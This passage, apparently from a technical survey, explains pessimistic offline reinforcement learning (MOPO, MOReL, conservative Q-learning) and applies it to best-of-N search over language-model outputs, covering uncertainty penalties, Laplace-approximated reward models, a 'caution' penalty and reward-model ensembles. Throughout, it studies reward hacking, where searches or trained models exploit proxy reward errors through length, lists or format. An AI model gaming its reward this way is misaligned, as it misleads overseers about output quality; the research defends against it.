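The clearest success came on a task different from the one in the recorded data. Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah had to jump. The best run in the data scored 1,809 on the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the same method without a penalty scored 2,971. The penalty doesn't always help. On one dataset for a one-legged hopper, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, MOPO scored 24, the version without a penalty scored 56, and imitating the recorded behaviour scored 112.

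MOReL, from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It divides pairs of state and action into known ones, where the simulator is guaranteed to be accurate to within a tolerance, and unknown ones. Inside the simulator,

- a known pair leads to the predicted next state and earns the usual reward;
- an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where each step earns −κ.

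The practical version trains four dynamics models and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold:

max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖ > threshold.

A policy under MOPO can accept one uncertain step to reach later rewards, whereas under MOReL that step ends the simulated run. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that also ends the run but gives zero reward afterwards. This is enough to deter the policy if rewards are normally positive. If they are mostly negative, the policy could benefit from ending the run early, which a large penalty κ, as in MOReL, prevents.

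Kidambi and colleagues ran the same learner with and without the halting rule. Without it, the real return climbed at first, but on three of the four simulated robots it could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, much like reward hacking in best-of-N. With the rule, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulator never greatly exceeded it. Performance still depended heavily on the data's coverage. On a simulated four-legged robot, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with data from a random one.

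### Lower values for actions absent from the data

Conservative Q-learning needs no simulator and no estimate of uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues change how the learner fits Q, by minimising

α (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The last term is the ordinary fitting error. The first term pushes down the values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which usually favours actions with high current values, and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

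For a single decision with a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α (μ(a)/π_data(a) − 1),

where r̂(a) is the average recorded reward and π_data(a) is the action's share of the record. Suppose that a common action makes up 99% of the record and a rare one 1%, that μ gives each a probability of one half, and that α = 0.02. The rare action loses 0.98 and the common one gains 0.01. The common action's value is now slightly too high, yet the average under μ has fallen by 0.49. Kumar and colleagues aim for exactly this kind of bound. With a large enough α, the policy's expected value is a lower bound on the truth, even though single values may not be. This avoids some needless underestimation.

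Leaving out α, the average reduction is the χ² divergence of μ from the data, a measure of how far two distributions differ that comes up again in "Keeping the choice close to the base model". The formula contains only proportions, so an action with 1% of a thousand records gets the same reduction as one with 1% of a billion. More records allow a smaller α, but someone has to choose it. For an action with no records, the formula would lower the value without limit. In a neural network, the values for different actions share parameters, which keeps the reduction finite, but the formula no longer gives its size.

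When trained on 1% of the available recorded play of Atari video games, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the better of two methods without the extra term scored 384. The advantage was smaller on most of the other games.

### Trouble with the uncertainty estimates

The theory assumes a valid margin, but the practical methods use a substitute for it. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked six substitutes against the simulator's actual errors. One test used data from other policies. For a harder test, on the errors that an optimiser finds and exploits, they trained policies without any penalty, took the five whose simulated returns most exceeded their real returns, and replayed their actions in the real environment.

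The spread of an ensemble's predictions tracked the true error best overall. For the cheetah, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 in the first test but only 0.61 in the second. For the hopper, it was 0.79 in both. One measure from earlier work had almost no correlation with the true error for the cheetah in either test. The drop in the ensemble's correlation for the cheetah is worrying because a penalty has to work on the cases that optimisation selects, and a check on ordinary data could make the penalty look better than it is.

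Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties detected large prediction errors better than they detected distance from the recorded data. A simulator can be accurate far from that data, and a penalty that tracks prediction error lets the policy visit those accurate regions. Penalising everything unusual would therefore give up some real gains, though it would be safer if the uncertainty estimate were overconfident.

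Settings mattered as much as the choice of measure. When Lu and colleagues tuned the measure, its weight λ, the number of models and the rollout length separately for each of 12 datasets, the average score rose from 34 for MOPO to 65. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 (partly because the measures have different scales) and the best rollout length from 5 to 47 steps. A single configuration for all the datasets, with a rule that adjusted λ automatically, scored 49. The score of 49 is the fairer figure for someone who has only recorded data and cannot test many configurations in the real environment.

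Researchers have also disagreed about random network distillation, which needs no ensemble. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights. The trained network should imitate well on inputs like the training data and poorly elsewhere, so its error can serve as a penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar et al., 2022) found that this error did not separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones well enough, and used a different kind of network instead. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin et al., 2023) traced the failure to the way the networks combined state and action, which made it hard for the policy to learn to reduce the penalty. With another way of combining them, the method performed about as well as ensembles. This difficulty should not affect best-of-N, which ranks finished candidates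 and trains no policy against the penalty, but the error would still need to be larger for overrated responses for the penalty to help.

### Was the simulator ever the problem?

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. This removed all model error, so every penalty became zero. The change should have helped every model-based method, but the methods failed completely on most tasks.

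They trace the problem to short rollouts. To keep simulator errors from building up, these methods usually start at a recorded state and simulate only a few steps, so some states can be reached only at the last step. Such a state appears in the data as a next state s′, whose value helps set the target for the state before it, but never as a starting state s, whose own value the learner would update. Its value therefore stays arbitrary, and training pushes the policy towards whichever of these states has the highest value.

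Sims and colleagues support this with the rewards the policy received during training, which stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. Simulator error could have explained the runaway Q-values only if those rewards had reached around 100 million. In a small test environment, correcting only the values at these edge states solved the problem. They conclude that the older penalties worked mainly by accident, because they kept the policy away from the edge, and propose applying pessimism to the learned values instead.

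Pessimism about values can also be too weak. A standard precaution is to train several Q-networks and use their lowest estimate. Kumar and colleagues compared such estimates with the policy's real return on a hopper dataset. The lowest estimate was too high by 3.7 million with two networks and by about 24,000 with 20, while conservative Q-learning's estimate was 43 too low. Taking the minimum did not help much when all the networks were learning from inflated targets.

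### From control problems to text

Language model search has counterparts for all the main parts of offline reinforcement learning.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Language model search |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token or step, or a whole response in best-of-N |
| Transition | Adding the action to the text |
| Estimated reward or value | The score from a reward model or value model |
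| Record | The reward model's training examples |
| Policy behind the record | Whoever or whatever wrote those examples |
| Learned policy | The search procedure |

Best-of-N has one state and many possible responses, so it corresponds to the single-decision case that Jin and colleagues analyse. Their three-step argument applies directly, given a valid Γ. Beam search and token-level decoding correspond to the case with several successive decisions.

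MOPO and MOReL carry over less directly, because text search has known dynamics and a learned reward. Their theory assumes the reverse, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. If the state is "4 × 12 = 48" and the action is "48 − 15 = 33", the next state is the two lines together, which can be predicted without error. MOPO's u would therefore be zero everywhere, and the penalty would not lower the score of a response that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues mention an extension that treats the reward as part of the next state, so that u also covers errors in predicting the reward. This is the form that matters for text, and "Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward" describes how researchers have used it.

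Dynamics error returns when the search relies on imagined outcomes. *World Models* gives the narrow definition of a world model from reinforcement learning, which is a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. A search over imagined web pages needs both. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a simulator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden state. For example, an imagined checkout page might look perfect even though the item has sold out. Continuations of a written solution need no such simulator, but they can still mislead if there are too few of them or a different model writes them. "Errors in the rollout model" covers both kinds of rollout.

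Some of the worst failures in offline reinforcement learning probably don't carry over. Q-values can grow without limit because the learner trains them on its own estimates. A reward model for complete responses learns from labels, so its mistakes don't feed back into its training. Edge states also don't arise if every rollout runs to the end of the response and is scored there. Mistakes can still feed back in a value model that learns from its own value one token later, as in one of the two training methods of Mudgal and colleagues, but the complete responses in the training data anchor the values to real scores.

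Jin and colleagues also assume that the rewards in the record come from the real reward function, apart from random noise. This assumption fits text search less well, because reward models often learn from labels that are consistently wrong, such as outcome labels that accept bad reasoning or step labels from a stronger model's completions. More data of the same kind would shrink the uncertainty without correcting the error, so the penalty would be small where the score is wrong.

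A valid Γ is also hard to find when the scorer is a large neural network. In the exploit example, the overrated response scores 1.1 and is worth 0, so its margin must be at least 1.1, while the margin for correct responses must stay well below that. Overrated responses are so rare that a test on random responses could easily miss them. A penalty can succeed without being valid, because it only has to push the overrated response below the correct ones. But then the guarantee no longer applies, and only experiments can show whether the penalty works.

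Pessimism is also harder to apply without the training data. An offline learner can count the entries in its dataset, measure distances to them or train an ensemble on them, but someone who searches with a published reward model often has only the model's weights. Without the training examples, they cannot calculate Λ or the share of the data that resembles a given response, and they cannot retrain the reward model with a conservative objective. They can still sample freely from the base model and use those samples to judge which responses are unusual. However, the samples show what the base model tends to write, which can differ from what the reward model has learned about, as Snell and colleagues suspected in the case of PaLM 2.

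## Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward

A search over finished responses can use MOPO's subtraction if the penalty measures doubt about the reward instead of doubt about a simulator. The program samples N responses, as in best-of-N, and returns the one with the highest penalised score

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ u(x, y).

Here r is the proxy reward, u estimates how uncertain that reward is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N. The estimate u can come from disagreement between several reward models (see "Ensembles of reward models") or, as in this section, from a single reward model. The section "How much pessimism to apply" covers how to choose λ without labelled answers.

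### What the penalty has to do

Take a good response g and an overrated response b that scores higher. The penalised search ranks g first if

λ [u(b) − u(g)] > r(b) − r(g).

Only differences in u between candidates for the same prompt matter. In the exploit example, the overrated response scores 1.1 and a correct one scores 1, so λu must be more than 0.1 larger for the overrated response, far less than the margin of 1.1 that a valid lower bound would need. The penalty must also keep correct responses above plainly wrong ones, which score 0. It fails to do so if λu is more than 1 higher for the correct responses. This could happen on hard prompts, where most typical responses are wrong and a correct one may look unusual.

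*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the estimated uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. If that holds, Jin and colleagues' three-step argument applies with this function as the margin. But a neural network's error can be large even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so the assumption needs testing for each estimator.

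Suppose that a penalty pushes 90% of the exploits below the correct responses and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. The exploits that can still win make up 0.01% of responses instead of 0.1%, so

accuracy = 0.9999^N − 0.5999^N.

| N | No penalty | 90% of exploits caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 5,120 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 51,200 | 0% | 0.6% | 60% |

If the penalty catches 90% of the exploits, the search can use ten times as many samples before accuracy falls to the same level. In general, catching a share c multiplies that number of samples by 1/(1 − c). Accuracy still declines eventually unless the penalty catches every exploit that could win, but the delay may be enough for someone who draws at most 512 samples. The penalty helps even more on the hard prompt from the second section, where only 1% of responses are correct. There, peak accuracy rises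 from 72% near N = 239 to about 95% near N = 460.

This calculation assumes that the penalty catches or misses each exploit independently. If all the exploits for a prompt share one pattern, the penalty might catch all of them on 90% of prompts and none on the other 10%. Accuracy averaged over prompts would then level off at about 90% instead of falling to zero.

### A Laplace approximation over the reward model's weights

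Many settings of a reward model's weights fit its training comparisons about equally well but give different scores to responses unlike those in the comparisons. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) trains only one model and estimates how much these scores would differ.

They train the reward model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction:

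W = W₀ + BA.

Because B and A are thin matrices, a rank-8 correction to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 16,000 weights to learn instead of a million. After ordinary training on preferences, the Laplace approximation turns the single set of LoRA weights θ̂ into a probability distribution.

1. Assume that, before seeing any data, each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/τ. Treat the trained weights θ̂ as the most probable ones given the comparisons.
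2. Near θ̂, replace the log-probability of the weights with a quadratic function. The weights then follow a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, where H = −∇² log P(comparisons | θ) + τI, evaluated at θ̂.
3. Treat the score as linear in the weights near θ̂, with gradient g(x, y). The score then has mean r(x, y) and variance v(x, y) = gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ̂. A response has high variance if its score depends on weights that the comparisons hardly constrain. The square root of v has the same form as the margin that Jin and colleagues derived for linear environments, with the gradient in place of their features.

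In a toy reward model with τ = 1, two weights each multiply one feature of the response. A comparison between two responses that differ by 1 in a feature adds 1/4 to that weight's entry in H if the model assigns each response an equal chance of winning, and less otherwise. If 396 such evenly matched pairs differ only in the first feature and 12 only in the second, the entries of H are 100 and 4, so the weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. A response with one unit of the first feature and none of the second therefore has a reward uncertainty of 0.1, while a response with the reverse has 0.5. Subtracting these uncertainties lowers the second response's reward by 0.4 more than the first's, which is more than enough to demote the second response if it is an exploit that leads by 0.1.

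A Laplace penalty reflects a shortage of comparisons but not a systematic mistake in their labels. Suppose the first feature is length, and the judges preferred the longer response in 60% of the 396 pairs even though length made the responses worse. The model would learn to reward length, and the weight's standard deviation would still be about 0.1, because there would be plenty of evidence for the wrong value.

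Yang and colleagues tried subtracting k√v and kv, where v is the variance and k corresponds to λ. The variance penalty, kv, penalizes the most uncertain responses more heavily. In the toy model, the less certain response has 5 times the standard deviation of the other but 25 times the variance.

The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and the proxy had only 70 million parameters. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell as N grew. Both penalties did considerably better than the ordinary proxy, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly the better of the two. Averaging several reward models also helped, and applying a Laplace penalty to that average helped further.

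The evidence is weak for the largest values of N because Yang and colleagues estimated every N from the same pool of responses. At N = 12,500, there is only one possible winner per prompt. To calculate H, the method also requires the reward model's training comparisons, which are often unavailable.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block designed a penalty that needs only the weights, some prompts and samples from the base model. They call it "caution" because it reverses "curiosity", which rewards a learning system for reaching situations it predicts badly. Caution has four steps.

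1. Sample responses from the base model to a set of ordinary prompts.
2. Run them through the frozen reward model and record its hidden state T(x, y) after a chosen layer. This is the list of numbers that the network has calculated from the text by that point.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor P, to output the same numbers from the same text.
4. During the search, use the squared prediction error as the penalty, u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

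The predictor should do well on responses like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones. Random network distillation, which has had mixed results in offline reinforcement learning, works the same way but uses a network with random weights as the target. Calculating u takes about as much compute as running the reward model, and the two can run in parallel.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples, all from GSM8K training problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. They rescaled r and u to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

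| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and reached a higher peak, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points between the peak and N = 512. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward, and on BIG-Bench Hard adding the reward halved the final accuracy. The best rule there ignored the reward model's score and picked the response whose features were easiest to predict. This rule avoids hacking the reward, but it no longer uses a cautious estimate of the reward.

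Selecting by the penalty alone ignores the reward, so it could be little better than drawing one response at random. The published peaks allow a partial check. At N = 1 every selection rule has the same accuracy, so no rule's peak can be lower than the accuracy of a single sample. The lowest peak is therefore an upper bound on that accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard the bound is 17.3% and the penalty alone scored 22.1%, so it beat a single sample by at least 4.8 points. On MATH-500 the bound is 11.5% and the penalty alone finished at 11.9%, with a margin of error of 1 point, so it may have gained nothing. The combination of reward and penalty finished below the bound on both benchmarks, so it could be worse than a single sample.

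### Which parts of caution matter

Yu, Wu and Block varied the strength of the penalty, λ, on GSM8K and compared two targets, the reward model's features and random features. In this test, λ = 0 means the reward alone and λ = 1 means the penalty alone, which implies a score of (1 − λ)r − λu. Accuracy at N = 512 was as follows:

| Strength | Reward model's features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
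| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Random features recovered less than 4 of the nearly 10 points that the reward model's features did, and never raised the peak above that of the reward alone. The target evidently has to represent something about the text that is relevant to the reward. The best strength, 0.8, gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward. (The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results.)

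The lowest peak accuracy on GSM8K in the random-feature test was 77.0%. This also lowers the upper bound on single-sample accuracy to about 77%, so the penalty alone beat a single sample by almost 3 points or more.

Predictors that fitted the features better worked slightly worse as penalties. Those with a simplified design had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 and reached final accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. Two that copied the reward model's design had errors of only 0.13 but finished at 80.2% and 78.4%. Yu, Wu and Block attribute this to the stronger predictors also learning to reproduce the features of unusual responses, which removes the signal the penalty relies on. But the differences are small, and among the simplified designs a larger error didn't improve accuracy.

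Taking the target from a deeper layer seemed to help, with final accuracy rising from 77% at layer 2 to 84% at layer 10. That test used only 100 problems, so the gain was seven more correct answers.

### Better answers or better formatting?

The accuracies on MATH-500 are suspiciously low. On GSM8K, the study agrees with NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a copy of the developer's model card, which reports 77.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the prompt includes eight worked examples. On MATH-500, none of the three selection rules got above 13.6%, but the benchmark listing *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* reports 48.9%. Yu, Wu and Block sampled quite randomly, at a temperature of 1, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Both choices could lower accuracy somewhat, but a drop by a factor of about four suggests a problem with the grading.

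According to the GSM8K prompt, a response should end with four hash signs and the answer. Yu, Wu and Block count a response as right if it gives the correct answer, but they do not say how their program finds the answer in the text. Format seems to affect the grading. In their appendix, they explain the performance of the penalty alone by noting that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, that some of these break the required format, and that the penalty filters those out. Filtering them out would raise accuracy only if the program marked them wrong.

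The paper's examples fit this reading. In one, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response without the hash signs first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Two other wrong responses that the reward model scored highly also lacked the hash signs, while all three correct responses shown as favoured by the penalty had them. The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also fits. Most of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score far higher. Bad reasoning rarely produces a score so far below chance, but a grader that couldn't find the model's answers easily could.

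Format alone could produce figures like those for GSM8K. Suppose that 80% of responses have the right answer, whatever their format, and that the grader accepts a right answer only if the response has the hash signs. A rule that picks a response with the hash signs 89% of the time would score 71%, and a rule that always picks one would score 80%, although the second is no better at finding correct reasoning.

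Someone who asks for a format wants it, so a search that increasingly returns badly formatted answers is still hacking its reward. But a line of code that discards responses without the hash signs would fix that more simply. The examples also contained arithmetic mistakes, so the penalty may penalise some bad reasoning as well. To measure how much, someone could regrade the same choices by their answers, whatever the format, and run ordinary best-of-N on only the correctly formatted responses. Until then, the ten-point gain on GSM8K is good evidence that the penalty can lower the ranking of unusual responses, but only weak evidence that it can do the same for wrong ones.

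### What the theorem assumes

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is linear and depends only on the part of the response inside a small subspace V. The proxy is also linear and agrees with the true reward inside V, but it can be arbitrarily wrong outside it. The predictor trains only on responses that lie entirely within V, so its error approximates how far a response extends outside V, where the proxy can be wrong. With a suitable λ, the regret stays below a constant however large N becomes, while the best true reward among the samples grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

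In the simplest case, a response consists of two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. The true reward is a, the proxy is a + b, and the penalty is |b|. With λ = 1, the penalised score is a + b − |b|, which equals a whenever b is positive, so a positive error no longer raises the score. The winner's true reward is at least the highest a among the half of the responses with positive b. With N = 4,096, that minimum averages about 3.4, compared with 2.57 for ordinary best-of-N and 3.63 for selecting by true reward.

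The theorem has little bearing on reward hacking in the strict sense, because the true reward of ordinary best-of-N never declines in this setting. As with the normally distributed noise in the second section, it keeps rising with N and remains a constant fraction of the perfect scorer's reward. Caution increases that fraction.

The theorem also needs training responses from inside V, where the proxy is right, whereas the experiments use the base model's own responses, which in the theorem extend in every direction. A linear predictor trained on those would learn its target perfectly, making the penalty zero everywhere. In practice, caution therefore relies on the predictor learning common responses better than rare ones. The weaker results from better-fitting predictors also suggest this. If exploits are common in the base model's output, the predictor will learn them as well.

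### How well estimated uncertainty tracks error

Accuracy after a search depends on the quality of the reward model, and possibly the grader, as well as the quality of u. A more direct test compares u with the reward model's actual error, which requires knowing the right answer. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew labels from those predictions and trained several new reward models on part of the data. For each pair of summaries, they could then compare the disagreement among the new models with the error in their combined prediction.

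The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 models and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so the estimated uncertainty accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose the next 4,096 comparisons for people to label gave no better a reward model than choosing them at random. The models' overall probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, but disagreement mostly failed to identify which predictions suffered from a lack of data.

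Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. If so, a Laplace approximation may do no better, since it covers only small changes to a single trained model.

A penalty can work even if u correlates poorly with the error. In the exploit example, u could be slight random noise on 99.9% of responses and large on the exploits. Its rank correlation with the error would be close to zero, but the penalty would still work. Conversely, u can correlate strongly with the error on ordinary responses but fail to flag the few that win a wide search. Gleave and Irving tested ordinary pairs of summaries from one dataset, so their result is better evidence about typical errors than about the errors that best-of-N finds.

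*RewardUQ* (2026), a broader test, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One is a Laplace approximation of only the reward model's final layer, and the other three rely on disagreement between several networks or randomly altered copies of one network. Each method puts an interval around every score, from r − βu to r + βu. A preference counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With a good method, many correct preferences are confident and few incorrect ones are.

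Of the four methods, the final-layer Laplace method came first in most settings but fell behind on one of the three training datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The Laplace method did much better when it started from a model that others had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than from a general language model, probably because its uncertainty depends entirely on how well the existing features describe a response. Larger models improved less than expected because they were more often confident when wrong, and an uncertainty penalty fails to catch confident mistakes.

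The final-layer method also leaves out the term in H that depends on how evenly matched a pair is. Once the features are fixed, its uncertainty u depends only on which responses were paired in the training data, not on their labels.

*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out searches and further training, so its results come from prepared pairs of responses. Lu and colleagues, who worked with simulators, had also tested the uncertainty on errors that an optimiser had exploited. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Gleave and Irving ran the equivalent test for best-of-N, which would be to collect the winners at large N, grade them, and check whether u is higher for the wrong winners than for correct responses to the same prompts.

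## Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models that score the same responses form an ensemble. If its members make different mistakes, a response that exploits one member should get ordinary scores from the others, and the disagreement between the scores can serve as the uncertainty u. The search then needs only the members' scores, not the gradients or hidden states that the single-model estimates in the previous section use. How well this works depends on how different the members' mistakes are.

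### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose that J reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_J. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning these into one number:

- the mean, r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_J)/J;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the J scores;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λV, where V is the average of (r_j − r̄)².

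In this invented case with five members and λ = 0.5, each rule picks a different response (in bold):

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | **3** | 1 | −5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | **2.52** |

A has the highest mean only because one member gives it an extremely high score. Under the minimum, C loses because of one fairly low score, although four of the five members prefer C to B. The variance penalty for C is small because its scores differ little, but the penalty is the same for high and low outliers, so a response with the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −7 would lose 8 points, just as A does. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

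*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out another problem with the minimum, which is that a single member can decide it for every response to a prompt. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so one member's scores for a prompt can all lie 100 points below the others'. The mean would still rank the responses correctly. The paper solves this by adding a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member towards the same zero point.

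### Best-of-N with an ensemble

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. Like Yang and colleagues, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same preferences. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate the disagreement among human annotators.

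When each ensemble member had 44 million parameters, all three rules beat the average single member at the largest N. They improved gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. Gold reward never fell as N grew under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

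Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the base model.

Ensembles can handle random label flips fairly easily, because the flips have no pattern from which every member could learn the same false rule. Human judges, however, may consistently favour something irrelevant, such as length. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models built on the same pretrained model are too similar. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

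The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often picked different summaries as the best of the same 64. Two models with the same pretraining agreed 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining agreed 26% of the time.

The model that picked each winner gave it an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Relative to the models with different pretraining, the model that picked the winner overestimated it by 0.53, and models with the same pretraining shared just over half of that overestimate.

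Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five and ran best-of-N. A larger T5 model judged how often the selected response beat an ordinary one. With 3-billion-parameter members and the mean rule, the win rates were as follows:

| Reward model | Summaries, N = 64 | Dialogue, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

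The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members and could make the same mistakes, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaLM 2 as the judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models on both tasks, but ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did significantly better than the other kind only on summaries.

Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the win rate of the best ensemble from 90.0% to 88.3% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.2% on dialogue. A cautious rule did slightly better than the mean only on summaries, and only for some of the ensembles with smaller members. These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because the search was smaller. With at most 64 candidates, few responses will have a score as extreme as A's in the table above. So this experiment is good evidence that ensembles choose better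 answers at modest N, but it hardly tests whether they prevent a decline at larger N.

### Training against an ensemble

Reinforcement learning can also use the ensemble's score to train the language model itself. This usually moves the output much further from its starting point than best-of-N does, so it is a harsher test of the ensemble.

In the training runs of Coste and colleagues, taking the lowest reward in the ensemble or penalising variance between its rewards reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model did eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times larger, which considerably reduced performance.

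Eisenstein and colleagues saw reward hacking in training too, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. They also looked at what the trained models wrote and found habits that every member rewarded:

- In dialogue, the share of responses in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
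- When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses in the data, yet the ensemble and three of its members ended up producing them half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

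Best-of-N could show the same habits because it uses the same scores. If a base model wrote lists in 8% of its responses, a set of 64 samples would include at least one list 99.5% of the time.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make ensemble members differ without pretraining each one separately. Their five members share one frozen model, and each has its own LoRA corrections. Such members tend to be too alike, so the training objective also encourages diversity by stacking the members' A matrices and favouring a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stacked matrix's overall size. For two members with one row of length 1 each, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

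With Llama 2 7B, the LoRA ensemble required training only 1.25% of the parameters. Accuracy on held-out preferences was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for a LoRA ensemble trained with a diversity term. With a much smaller model, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues then trained language models against the ensemble. On summaries, the gold reward still declined when they used the ensemble's mean reward, but subtracting the members' standard deviation from it prevented the decline. They warn that the penalty may also hold back good responses that are only slightly unusual. They did not test best-of-N, where the effect could differ.

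### What five correlated members are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble loses when its members share errors. They write member j's score as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

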